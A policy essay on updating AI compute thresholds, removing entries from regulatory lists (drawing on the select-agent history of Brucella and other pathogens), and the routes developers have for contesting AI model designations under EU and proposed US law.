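Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a method for the second purpose. An expert panel would meet regularly and lower the threshold whenever a developer reached a given level of performance with less compute than before. If a model trained with 2.5 × 10^24 operations matched one that had needed 10^25, the panel could cut the threshold to a quarter of its previous value. The panel would use a broad set of capability tests and leave a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. The proposal leaves open which tests to use, and the panel would have to decide whether an improvement on ordinary benchmarks also applied to dangerous abilities.

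### The EU and California

The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite this as a way to update the threshold without full approval by the European Parliament. Parliament and the member states' governments can still veto the change, normally within three months, but the process is much faster than amending the AI Act itself.

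Under the Act, the Commission must use this power when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, taking into account developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Act doesn't specify whether the figure should rise or fall. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, but it would have to rise if "the state of the art" means the largest models. The Commission can also amend the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act.

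The Commission had not used this power to change the figure by July 2026, when the amended text of the Act still gave 10^25. It has been quicker to revise figures that it controls alone, raising its indicative threshold for general-purpose models tenfold between the draft and final versions of its 2025 guidelines. Guidelines are easier to change because they only explain how the Commission interprets the law, but for the same reason developers can rely on them less.

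California's Senate Bill 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether and how to update the law's definitions, including that of a frontier model. The department must consider, among other things, whether a developer could tell before training a model that the law would apply. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department can't change the threshold itself, so the legislature would have to pass a bill, which would normally take effect the following January. Over that year, the largest training runs would grow about fivefold if they kept doubling every 5.2 months.

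### Companies that revise their own thresholds

AI companies can rewrite their safety frameworks whenever they like, and they have made far more changes than the EU or California have. Some changes made the frameworks more demanding, such as Google DeepMind's addition of lower "tracked" levels in April 2026. But Stelling and colleagues found that two companies weakened commitments in 2025 without clearly explaining why.

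xAI's February version promised that outside testers would check its safeguards. The August version made no such promise, and said in several places what the company "may" do where the earlier one had said what it "would" do. Google DeepMind had set one of its thresholds for AI research at substantially faster progress than in 2020–2024, with a doubling as the example. Its next version kept "substantially" but dropped both the example and the dates. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

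Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may change its published text without changing what it does, and that some of the original commitments may have been badly designed. They contrast these cases with Anthropic's removal in 2026 of its promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic explained that change at length, so readers could at least judge whether its reasons were good.

Several companies also measure their risks against competitors' models. The same version of Google DeepMind's framework allowed the company to justify a release by how little risk it added to what competitors had already released. Meta's threshold applies only if its model "would uniquely enable" a threat. These relative thresholds have the same drawback as the export rule's. If one company releases a dangerous model, the others can release similar ones and say they added little risk. But the Frontier Model Forum,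 an industry group, has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage when competitors use weaker safeguards.

Companies are worse at adding new kinds of danger to their lists. Nine of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for commitments to look for risks nobody had identified before. Ten scored 10% or less on having a way to add newly discovered risks to the framework. In its original framework, OpenAI promised a dedicated team effort to find new categories of risk, but its current framework scored no more than 10% on looking for them.

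California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and, after any material change, to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law does not require the justification to be convincing, but it does give outsiders the kind of explanation that the xAI and Google DeepMind revisions lacked. Both revisions came before the law took effect.

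### Who should be allowed to move it

Arnold and Bernardo (2025) call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy" in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, a response to a study that California's governor commissioned. They argue that without updating, a law's scope will by default stop matching what legislators intended. The law may cover models it shouldn't, miss models it should cover, or both.

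The argument is convincing for compute thresholds, since the trends that make them outdated are already visible. But an updating clause isn't enough. President Biden's 2023 order told the Commerce Department to define which models companies had to report and to update the definition regularly, with a threshold of 10^26 operations as a stopgap. The stopgap was still in use when President Trump rescinded the order 15 months later. The EU's clause has no deadline. The select agent laws have one, but the departments apply it only to the start of a review. A clause would be more effective if an agency's inaction had a consequence. For instance, the threshold might move by a set formula unless the agency published reasons for keeping it.

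Choosing who makes the update is harder. An agency can act faster than a legislature and can employ people who understand the tests. Arnold and Bernardo list three worries about letting an agency do it: companies may find the changes unpredictable, the agency may stretch the law to cover things legislators never intended, and it may lack the staff or knowledge. They suggest regular, scheduled reviews, advance notice with a chance to comment, and enough funding and expert help. They would also limit future changes by putting a purpose clause in the law. One of their examples would confine updates to models that are the most advanced in at least one field, or that "materially and substantially increase the risk" of a named harm. This covers both reasons for moving a threshold, so legislators would still need to say which matters more when they conflict.

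Their second worry is that an agency will regulate too much. The supercomputer limits and the company frameworks suggest that it is at least as likely to regulate too little. The firms that gain from a looser threshold are few, know the subject well and can afford to lobby. The people a misused model might harm don't know that they are the ones at risk. An agency that depends on companies for its information, as any AI regulator will for some time, is especially exposed to this pressure.

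Legislators could make a threshold harder to loosen than to tighten. The agency could tighten it immediately and explain later, as HHS did with the chimeras, but would have to publish its evidence before loosening it. The drawback is that the list would grow more easily than it shrinks. Congress tried something similar with supercomputers, and the notice period delayed increases in the threshold but stopped none. The requirement to justify each increase was more useful because it gave the auditors something to check.

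Loosening a threshold is sometimes right, as it was when the limit reached desktop computers. But the agency should have to show that the models it wants to exempt are harmless enough. Before raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, for example, the Commission could test whether a sample of models between the two figures can help with weapons and hacking, and publish a summary of the results. If some of them proved dangerous, it could still raise the threshold and designate those models individually.

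## Removing an entry

Raising a threshold takes many models off a list at once. Officials can also remove a single entry, but with pathogens this has often taken years. HHS first asked the public in February 2015 about removing three species of Brucella bacteria, and the removal took effect in January 2025.

### How listing hindered work on Brucella

Brucella causes brucellosis, which makes cattle and bison miscarry and gives people a long fever that antibiotics can cure. Feedstuffs' *USDA expands ability to study brucellosis in wildlife, livestock* reports that American production losses from the disease fell from more than $400 million in 1952 to less than $1 million by 2020. But it was still spreading in wildlife around Yellowstone and in feral pigs.

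*Brucella abortus*, which mainly infects cattle, was on the first select agent list. In a letter to two senators who had asked for a review, USDA (2012) and CDC explained that several countries had included Brucella in their weapons programmes before the Biological Weapons Convention. They added that the bacteria are easy to produce, that small airborne doses readily infect people, and that no human vaccine was available.

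The listing made one important kind of experiment almost impossible. A realistic way to test a vaccine for bison is to pen vaccinated animals with infected ones and see which catch the disease. A naturally infected animal is normally excluded from the select agent rules. But under the policy set out in APHIS's January 2024 proposal, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication*, the exclusion ends if someone moves the animal to an artificial setting to expose healthy ones. The vaccine trial then becomes select agent work, and few institutions can keep a herd of bison in a high-containment laboratory.

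Jack Rhyan, an APHIS scientist, lost two studies this way. In April 2010 the agency's select agent office told him that any sample from a confirmed infected animal counted as select agent material. A month later it said that samples did not count until a laboratory had found the bacteria in them. In *Inaccuracies in the Advisory Letter on Violations of the Select Agent Regulations*, Rhyan (2019) maintains that he followed the later advice until August 2017, when officials accused his group of violations and issued a policy that his methods would have violated. By then he had stopped his bison and elk studies, and his team was killing the animals. The memo gives only his side of the dispute, but Northern Ag Network's *Regulatory Path Finally Cleared for Brucellosis Research* also reports that regulations stopped brucellosis research in Montana and Colorado in 2017.

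The U.S. Cattlemen's Association told Feedstuffs that the country had 11 facilities capable of this research in 1996 and none in 2020. But USDA and CDC had told the senators that the number of institutions registered for *B. abortus* rose from 123 in 2003 to 168 in 2012. Both counts could be right, because a diagnostic laboratory can register to keep the bacteria without having space to house bison. An agency that counted only registrations would have missed the loss of research facilities.

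Listed agents were also difficult to ship. According to APHIS, few couriers would carry them, and many laboratories could not afford the cost. Laboratories therefore shared fewer samples, which slowed work on better diagnostic tests. Livestock groups told HHS that existing tests often gave false positives, which can threaten a ranch's business.

### Where the time went

The successful attempt at removal began on 17 March 2020, when both departments asked for comments. HHS received 335, of which 325 supported removing at least one of the species and two favoured keeping them. The removal took effect 58 months after the request for comments.

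| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| First comments, and preparation for the committee | 17 March to 12 June 2020 | 3 |
| Seven committee meetings | 12 June to 11 December 2020 | 6 |
| Wait for a published proposal | 11 December 2020 to 30 January 2024 | 37.5 |
| Comments on the proposal | 30 January to 1 April 2024 | 2 |
| Work on the final rule | 1 April to 17 December 2024 | 8.5 |
| Wait for the rule to take effect | 17 December 2024 to 16 January 2025 | 1 |

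Almost two-thirds of the time passed between the committee's last meeting and the proposal, and it is not clear why. The pandemic and the administrative changes bundled with the removals probably explain part of the gap. HHS also wrote two rules on laboratory-made coronaviruses in those years.

An earlier attempt to remove all three species had already failed before the pandemic. HHS proposed it in January 2016, with the support of its advisory committee and of 14 of the 16 people who had commented on the species. A year later HHS announced in the Federal Register (2017) that it would not change the list "at this time". It wrote that it had considered experts' advice, but gave no specific reason. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2017) contains almost the same wording, although 18 of the 24 people who commented had supported APHIS's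 proposals.

One possible reason is that the Defense Department had sent out anthrax samples in 2015 that may still have been alive. The 2017 rules tightened the requirements for killing such samples, and officials may not have wanted to shorten the list in the same document. They may also have run out of time, since they published the rules on the last full day of the Obama administration.

New scientific evidence doesn't seem to explain the removal either. HHS gave much the same reasons for it in 2016 as in 2024: few patients die, drugs work and people rarely infect each other. The change since the 2012 letter was also mostly one of emphasis. In 2016 HHS still accepted that a small dose could infect someone, but it gave more weight to what happened after infection. Because the statute doesn't set weights for the factors, officials could have kept or removed Brucella on the same evidence.

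Public pressure did grow, from 16 people commenting on Brucella in 2015 to more than 300 in 2020, including ranchers, state veterinarians and wildlife groups. Congress had also told the Department of Agriculture in 2018 to consider harm to research. In October 2020, at the request of a Montana senator, APHIS issued a draft policy that would allow some outdoor studies while Brucella stayed on the list. Relaxing the most harmful duty can be a useful stopgap when removal is slow, but this draft came three years after Rhyan's studies ended.

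### Other removals and refusals

Removal went faster after President Obama asked for a shorter list in a 2010 order. HHS published a proposed list in October 2011 and the final one a year later. The entries it removed included the two species of Coccidioides, a fungus that causes the lung disease Valley fever (Federal Register, 2012).

APHIS reports that since the fungus was removed from the list, researchers have done more work on Valley fever, officials have done more to inform people at risk, and doctors know the disease better. It presents this as a precedent for Brucella. The case is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of what removal achieved. APHIS gives no figures, and it notes that climate change is contributing to the disease in California. A growing disease would attract more attention whether or not the fungus was listed.

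APHIS removed African horse sickness virus from the list in January 2025 over the objection of one of the only two people who commented. The opponent said that insects able to carry the virus are widespread in the United States, that the virus kills many of the horses it infects, and that no vaccine is available in the country and importing one for the right strain could take months. APHIS accepted most of these points, but replied that an attacker would need both the virus and the insects in the same place, and that vaccines existed abroad.

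The argument about insects is a good reason to think the virus would make a poor weapon. The argument about vaccines is weaker, because horses would be dying while the government looked for a supplier. APHIS still concluded that the objection did not "call into question" its reasons, one of which was that an effective vaccine existed.

HHS was less willing to remove clade I, the more dangerous variant of monkeypox virus. Three commenters asked for its removal, citing an approved vaccine, low mortality and limited spread through casual contact. One warned that the listing could hinder wastewater monitoring. HHS answered that diagnostic laboratories were already exempt and that "more data would be needed" before removal. It promised to consider data from current outbreaks at the next review.

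In the same rule, HHS gave uncertainty as a reason not to add four hantaviruses. So when the evidence was uncertain, HHS left the list as it was, with monkeypox on it and the hantaviruses off. Monkeypox may well be more dangerous than the hantaviruses, but the statute has the same criteria for adding an agent as for keeping one.

HHS has sometimes kept an entry that it agreed did not belong. It left the botulinum bacteria in Tier 1 to spare laboratories from following two sets of rules. It has also kept the bacteria that cause Q fever and epidemic typhus, although in January 2016 it concluded that neither "pose[s] a severe threat to public health and safety", wording close to the legal standard for listing. In 2017 it dropped its plan to remove them and Brucella. It asked about removing the two again in 2020, but still kept them in the 2024 revision.

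### Why officials keep entries

An official who removes an agent from the list takes a personal risk. If someone later uses the agent in an attack, investigators will find the official's name on the decision. If the agent stays on the list and the restrictions delay a vaccine by ten years, nobody can say whose fault it was. Removing an entry also requires a new regulation, while keeping it requires no work.

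The benefits of removing an entry can look small when the main ones are not priced. HHS expected three of the 112 institutions registered for Brucella to leave the programme, and estimated the government's net saving at $8,796. A laboratory that wanted to start working with the bacteria would save about $29,000 in registration work. HHS did not put a value on the vaccines or tests that researchers might develop, although these were the main reason for removal. An official who considered only the costs HHS had priced would rarely remove an entry.

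Removing Brucella also required two departments to agree, because the bacteria threaten both people and animals. In 2016 HHS proposed removing three species and APHIS only two. If both proposals had taken effect, laboratories would still have had to register for the third species.

There are better reasons for caution. HHS admitted that it could not measure how much removal would raise the risk of theft or use as a weapon, though it expected the increase to be small. Registered laboratories also make mistakes. Between 2003 and 2012 the programme received 56 reports of *B. abortus* being lost or released, including accidental exposures of laboratory staff, but most of the safety rules that prevent such accidents do not depend on the list.

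A mistaken removal could also be hard to reverse. Laboratories would stop tracking their stocks and could send samples to others that had never registered. If officials then put the agent back on the list, they would have to find all of it again. Institutions can lose track even of agents that are on the list. Since 2003 the programme has received at least 100 reports from institutions that found select agents they didn't know they had, often in samples left behind by former staff.

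The Pasteur strain of anthrax shows why an entry that looks harmless may still belong on the list. It lacks the genes for anthrax toxin and can't cause the normal disease. Another weakened strain, Sterne, has the toxin genes but no capsule, and has been exempt since 2003. Officials kept the Pasteur strain on the list because someone could combine the two to make fully virulent anthrax. By 2016 HHS thought this was difficult enough to justify removing the strain, but after adverse comments APHIS decided in 2024 to keep it. A regulator deciding whether to remove a weak AI model should ask what it could do together with other models or tools that anyone can get.

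### Grounds for removing an AI model

The biological cases suggest several grounds for taking an AI model off a list, each of which needs different evidence.

**Equal ability is freely available.** If anyone can download a model that is just as good at hacking, restricting a closed model mainly hinders people who obey the rules. People who wanted Brucella off the list made a similar point when they noted that the bacteria are endemic worldwide. Officials should compare the two models on the ability that led to the designation, using the same tests and equally good elicitation. They should also compare costs, because a lone attacker who can pay for an account with a closed model may not be able to afford the hardware needed to run a very large open-weight one.

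**Defences have caught up.** This is the equivalent of having antibiotics for brucellosis. For hacking, a regulator could run the model against fully updated software. Fixing the flaws the model originally found should not be enough, because it may be able to find new ones. Defenders still seem to be some way behind, since thousands of AI-found flaws in Anthropic's ledger were not yet marked as fixed. The dispute over horse vaccines suggests that officials should count only defences that people already have in place.

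**The first assessment was wrong.** Mistakes will be common if regulators designate models whenever they cannot rule out a danger. The fairly accurate test in the earlier example flagged 3.6 harmless models in a batch of 40. A regulator that tested one such batch a year and never removed anything would have about 11 mistaken entries after three years. A low score on a second test is weak evidence of safety. Officials should therefore look for what went wrong the first time, such as answers that had leaked into the training data, and then confirm the low score with a different kind of test.

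**The developer has retired the model.** Companies routinely withdraw old models when they release new ones, but they usually keep the weights, which someone could steal. A developer could document that it had deleted every copy it knew of, much as a laboratory accounts for its stocks when it leaves the select agent programme. Proving that no other copy existed would be much harder.

### How long before open-weight models catch up

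Open-weight models improve quickly enough to make a slow removal process almost useless. Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI estimated a gap about twice as long for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

Suppose the government restricts a closed model on its release day because of its hacking ability, and open-weight models match it 6.5 months later, so the restriction loses most of its purpose. If officials started the removal process on the release day and took as long as they did over Brucella, they would lift the restriction more than four years late. If they took only the 11.5 months that passed between the Brucella proposal and the removal, they would still be five months late. A 60-day comment period alone would take up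 almost a third of those 6.5 months.

Officials can act much faster when they want to, as the Commerce Department did when it lifted its controls on Anthropic's models after less than three weeks. But that decision involved only two models, and many customers wanted them back. A regulator with a longer list could easily leave less prominent models on it.

The choice of lag also matters. If officials lifted a restriction on hacking after three months, based on the overall lag, they would be three or four months too early. Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, without material about cyberattacks. A model can therefore be close to the frontier overall but further behind in the ability that worries officials. Neither estimate measures help with biological weapons, where the gap could be quite different.

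Both estimates compare models that the public can use. If the American government and its trusted partners received a model six weeks before its public release, a restriction that began when they received it would stay useful for about eight months instead of 6.5. The lag could also change if developers of open-weight models filtered more of their training data or stopped publishing weights. Officials can therefore use the estimates to decide when to review a designation, but they should test an actual open-weight model before lifting it.

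### Expiry dates and removal on request

A regulator could give every designation an expiry date, not only emergency ones. Six months would be a reasonable first term for a model designated for its hacking ability. To renew the designation, officials might have to show that no open-weight model had yet matched the designated one on their tests.

*B. abortus* stayed on the select agent list through four reviews. Officials had to publish a list at the end of each review, but the entry remained unless they decided to remove it. An expiry date would instead remove the entry unless they decided to keep it, so they would have to find evidence that it was still needed.

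Expiry dates would also keep the list short. If officials designated one model a month and removed none, the list would have 36 entries after three years. With six-month terms, it would have six entries if no designations were renewed and 12 if each were renewed once. In the second case, officials would make two decisions a month, one on a new model and one on a renewal, which seems manageable for an agency that already tests models.

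The main danger is that a designation might lapse because the agency was short of staff or lost track of it. The law could allow one automatic extension of, say, 30 days, and require the agency to warn the public when the extension is used. Officials might also renew every designation with the same standard paragraph, as HHS and APHIS nearly did when they kept Brucella in 2017. Requiring fresh test results for each renewal would make this harder.

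The alternative is to let someone ask for removal, as developers can in the EU. This works best for mistaken assessments, because the developer knows its model well and has an incentive to look for errors in the test. It works less well when the reason for removal is a change outside the listed model. For example, a hospital that lost access to the model may not know that an open-weight model is now as capable, or have the staff to prove it.

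AI developers will ask for removal much sooner than ranchers did. The people who gained from removing Brucella from the list were scattered and took years to submit hundreds of comments. An AI company has lawyers and a product it cannot sell, so it could file a request on the day of the designation. Officials would hear many arguments for removal and few against. Expiry dates oblige officials to test the model again before deciding, but they don't correct this imbalance, because a company can also lobby against renewal.

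A regulator could use both methods. A designation could expire after six months, and the developer could ask for an earlier decision if it had new evidence that the original test was wrong. To limit repeated requests, the regulator could refuse to consider a further request without more new evidence.

### Duties that outlast removal

Removing Brucella from the list ended the duties meant to stop deliberate misuse but left those that protect laboratory workers and public health. Laboratories should still handle the bacteria under the same high-containment conditions, and APHIS requires a $150 permit to move them. The national programme to eradicate brucellosis continues under a different law. The Minnesota Department of Health told laboratories that they no longer had to send a federal report or destroy samples within seven days of identifying the bacteria. They still had to report cases to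 the state immediately.

A regulator could divide the duties for AI models in a similar way, but which duties should continue depends on why it removed the model from the list.

| Reason for removal | Duties that could end | Duties that should continue |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ability is freely available | Limits on who can use the model | Reporting serious incidents |
| Defences have caught up | Limits on who can use the model | Securing the weights, reporting incidents, retesting when better tools appear |
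| The first assessment was wrong | All duties that came with the designation | None, though the regulator should keep the test records |
| The developer has retired the model | Limits on users and reports on their activity | Securing the weights until the developer deletes them or open-weight models catch up |

The duty to guard a model's weights against theft serves little purpose once a thief could download an equally capable model. But open-weight models may match a model in hacking and still be well behind it in biology, so the regulator should check the model's other dangerous abilities before ending the duty. Keeping the duty by mistake does less harm than keeping limits on access by mistake, because the duty hardly affects outside researchers.

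The case for retesting is stronger for models than for microbes, because better tools can make an old model more capable. If officials removed a model from the list because defences had become good enough, they should test it again when such tools appear, and be able to restore the designation quickly.

Restoring a removed entry would achieve little once the developer had published the model's weights. Officials could open a hosted model to more users on fairly modest evidence, but they should therefore ask for much stronger evidence before lifting any restriction on publishing its weights.

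## Contesting a designation

A developer that thinks a designation is mistaken can wait for it to expire or challenge it. The developer can contest the rule itself, the measurement behind the decision, how officials applied the rule to a particular model, or the duties that follow from the designation.

| What the challenger disputes | Example for pathogens | Example for AI models |
|---|---|---|
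| The criteria | Commenters ask why Nipah virus belongs in Tier 1 when similar agents do not | A developer argues that 10^25 operations no longer indicates an advanced model |
| The measurement | A laboratory disputes the lethal dose behind a toxin limit | A developer disputes a test score or an estimate of training compute |
| The application to one item | A laboratory shows that its strain is too weak to be a severe threat | A developer shows that its large model performs poorly |
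| The duties | Researchers ask to study Brucella outdoors while it stays on the list | A developer agrees to guard the weights but disputes limits on who can use the model |

### Weakened strains and refused registrations

Laboratories often dispute how the select agent list applies to one item by asking officials to exclude a weakened strain or a toxin modified to be less potent. The burden of proof is on the laboratory, which has to supply scientific evidence that the item is not a severe threat. A good application for a weakened strain identifies the genetic change that weakens it, compares its lethality in animals with that of the parent strain, and explains why it is unlikely to regain its strength.

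Officials have excluded vaccine strains of Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus and Junin virus, as well as botulinum toxins whose paralysing enzyme no longer works. The programme publishes each exclusion, which covers every laboratory, so others don't have to apply again.

An exclusion based on good evidence can still overlook an unusual case. Officials excluded from the list plague bacteria that lack the genes they need to take up iron efficiently. In 2009 a researcher at the University of Chicago died after becoming infected with such a strain. Investigators found that he had an inherited disorder that overloads the body with iron, which may have made up for the bacteria's defect. The exclusion remains, which is reasonable because the legal test concerns a severe threat to the public. But the case shows that a strain's weakness can depend on its host, just as an AI model's weakness can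 depend on whether its user can supply the knowledge it lacks.

If officials refuse an exclusion, the laboratory can ask them to reconsider, and they must give written reasons. Separate appeals cover registration and staff access. An institution has 30 days to appeal if the programme denies, suspends or revokes its registration, and a person who is refused access has 180 days. A laboratory that loses its registration must stop work at once, even if it appeals.

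Someone who thinks an agent should not be on the list at all can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. A judge would ask whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its decision rationally, and would usually defer to the agency's scientific predictions. HHS would be most vulnerable where it failed to answer an important comment, as it arguably did on Nipah. Even then, the court might only send the decision back to HHS for a better explanation.

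The select agent law also lets the government ask a judge to read national security material in private when a person challenges a refusal of access in court. If the judge thinks the person needs some of it to respond, the government can delete the sensitive details or provide a summary. A court could handle a classified AI test in much the same way.

### The EU's exception for harmless large models

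To use the exception in Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a developer has to show that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has specific characteristics that keep it from presenting systemic risk. Since the legal standard refers to the most advanced models, the obvious evidence is a comparison with them on a wide range of tests. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model remains classified as presenting systemic risk. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, and the developer must comply in the meantime.

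A different procedure applies when the Commission has designated a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. The developer can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed since the decision, and again six months after any refusal. It must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. This works well if newer models have surpassed the designated one, but less well if the original test was faulty, because the Commission could reply that the fault is not new.

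The developer can also ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, but it normally has only two months and ten days to do so. If it discovered a flaw in the test in the fourth month, it would have missed that deadline and could not yet request a reassessment. The Commission could still correct its mistake voluntarily.

It is unclear whether any developer has used these procedures, because the Commission does not have to publish notifications or its replies. The best guide is the Digital Markets Act, which also uses numerical thresholds to identify "gatekeeper" platforms. Companies that meet the thresholds can argue that they are exceptions. In September 2023 the Commission accepted such arguments for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser, but not for TikTok. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, sued that November. The court refused to suspend the designation during the case, and ruled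 against ByteDance in July 2024.

The case took eight months, which is quick for that court. But Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models would match a closed model's hacking ability in about six and a half months, so the restriction could lose most of its purpose before a developer won a case of that length.

### American restrictions and the courts

Executive Order 14409 gives developers no appeal against a decision that their model is a covered frontier model. Under a standard clause, it also creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government, though such clauses don't prevent lawsuits under other laws. To sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, a developer would have to show that the NSA's decision was final and had legal consequences, and the government could reply that decisions under a voluntary framework have none.

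Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the administration typically avoids the courts and ordinary rulemaking. It adds that large companies may prefer this, as long as they are confident of their influence over officials.

Export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June, are binding but even harder to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on court review. A company generally has 45 days to appeal within the department, and the restriction normally stays in force during the appeal. Anthropic's models were available again in 19 days, before the deadline to appeal would have passed.

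Courts can still hear claims that the department violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. The second kind is hard to win. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to block export restrictions on a Chinese textile company because the company had not shown that the department broke a clear and specific command in the statute. The theory of exports used in June may be strained, as the essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argued, without being a clear violation of the law.

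A constitutional claim would probably rely on freedom of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption, an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Model weights are a harder case because people can't read them as they read code, but a researcher who publishes weights is also sharing results. The developer of a closed model would have to argue that the model's answers are speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument about a chatbot at an early stage of a lawsuit.

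If courts treated a model as speech, they might require much more of the government. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof, and can block a film only briefly in the meantime. But a court might see a limit on a model's hacking as a rule about what the model does, which the government could defend more easily.

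The argument from statutory authority is stronger. Just Security expects courts to block any mandatory licensing process that had no plausible basis in a statute, but they can do so only if someone sues. OpenAI agreed to delay GPT-5.6 when the government asked, and a company that complies with a request has little to challenge. A company may also decide not to sue because it wants government contracts or fears worse treatment. Companies do sometimes go to court. The Center for American Progress notes that the administration has been fighting in federal courts to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which is a separate dispute from the one over its models.

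### The suit for the framework's text

A developer can't easily contest criteria it has never seen. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Protect Democracy, 2026) lists the defendants as the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. In its complaint, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to act quickly because, it said, the value of the records was "measured in weeks".

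Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government replied with 132 pages in September, but he stressed how little they revealed. That month Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories, including the framework's text and the legal authority for it. On 30 October the government withheld every record it had found in those categories. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government did so despite a September agreement between the two sides.

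According to Bot Mutiny, the only record the government identified as covering legal authority is a seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May. Officials withheld it as confidential legal advice and internal deliberation, so developers and the public can't check whether it contains a good legal argument.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November, and none seems to have followed by early December. In such a suit, the government has to justify what it withholds, and the judge can read the documents in private. Judges usually defer to officials on classified material, so Protect Democracy may have a better chance with records withheld on other grounds. Even if it wins everything, the court will only order the release of documents and won't decide whether any model deserved its designation.

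### The two bills in Congress

Two bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July would give developers a way to appeal. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown or a lesser measure after certain incidents. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

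| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for an order | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened, such as a loss of control |
| First appeal | Hearing request within 10 days, decision within 30 more | Petition within 48 hours, decision within 5 days; silence counts as refusal |
| Evidence the developer sees | Everything the Secretary relied on | Not specified |
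| Burden of proof at the first appeal | On the Secretary | Not specified |
| Restriction during the first appeal | Continues | Continues |
| Expiry | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, which is renewable | Not specified |
| Court review | Federal district court in Washington, after a final order | Federal appeals court in Washington, on a petition within 60 days |

A high score on a hacking test would not trigger the AI Kill Switch Act, because its definition of an incident excludes structured testing. Disputes would mostly be about what happened and whether the ordered response was proportionate. The bill's short deadlines suit an emergency, but a developer could lose its first appeal without receiving a reply.

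The FRONTIER Act is fairer, with some large exceptions. The Secretary who issued the order also chooses the hearing officer. The standard of proof is "adequate evidence", which the bill does not define. In court, a judge can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful, so in practice the developer has to show what the Secretary got wrong.

Courts also could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds unless a final order followed. The Secretary could therefore restrict a model for 45 days and let the order lapse without a judge examining the evidence. The June shutdown lasted less than half that long. The Secretary could not repeat the order without materially different facts.

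Another clause could discourage the department from publishing its methods. Before issuing a final order, the Secretary has to prepare a technical assessment only if the department has published methods that bear on the risk, so a department that had published no such methods could skip the assessment. Congress could fix this by requiring an assessment in every case.

The bill would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an export control imposed for that reason. But officials might give a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, and the court would then have to determine their real purpose.

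Neither bill seems to have passed either chamber by early December. A September copy of LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

### A disputed hacking score

Suppose the NSA's classified test has 200 hacking tasks and a cut-off of 60%. A developer's model solves 126 of them, or 63%, and officials restrict it. The developer believes its model is less capable than the score suggests.

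The developer first needs to know the score, the cut-off and the conditions of the test, such as the tools the model had and the number of attempts at each task. It also needs records of what the model did, because some errors can't be found from the score alone. Suppose the records show that 16 tasks accidentally revealed their answers, as a label in one of OpenAI's biological tests did, and that the model solved all 16. Without those tasks, the model solved 110 of 184, or 59.8%, which is just below the cut-off.

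The NSA could keep the tasks secret by letting a few of the developer's staff or lawyers with security clearance read the records on government premises, and banning them from sharing the records with the people who train models. If the FRONTIER Act applied, the Secretary would have to show the developer everything the order was based on. The bill makes no exception for classified evidence at the hearing, so officials might avoid relying on the NSA's test or argue about how much they had to show.

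Someone other than the NSA and the developer should repeat the test. A cleared laboratory could run new tasks of similar difficulty, after confirming that it had exactly the same model file. It would also need a helpful-only version of the model, so that refusals did not lower the score.

A developer that can repeat the test and choose the lowest score may get under the cut-off by luck. If the model's true success rate is 63% and the tasks are independent, it has about a 17% chance of scoring below the 60% cut-off on a new set of 200 tasks. With three repeats, the chance of at least one such score rises to 43%. The tester should therefore combine the results of all valid tests.

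On each issue, the burden of proof could fall on the side that has the information. Officials know how they ran the test, so they should have to show that it was sound and that the model scored above the cut-off. The developer should have to prove any claim that the model performs worse in ordinary use or that its safeguards work. Requiring a developer to prove that its model is harmless would be too much, because even a low score is weak evidence of safety.

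### Restrictions during an appeal

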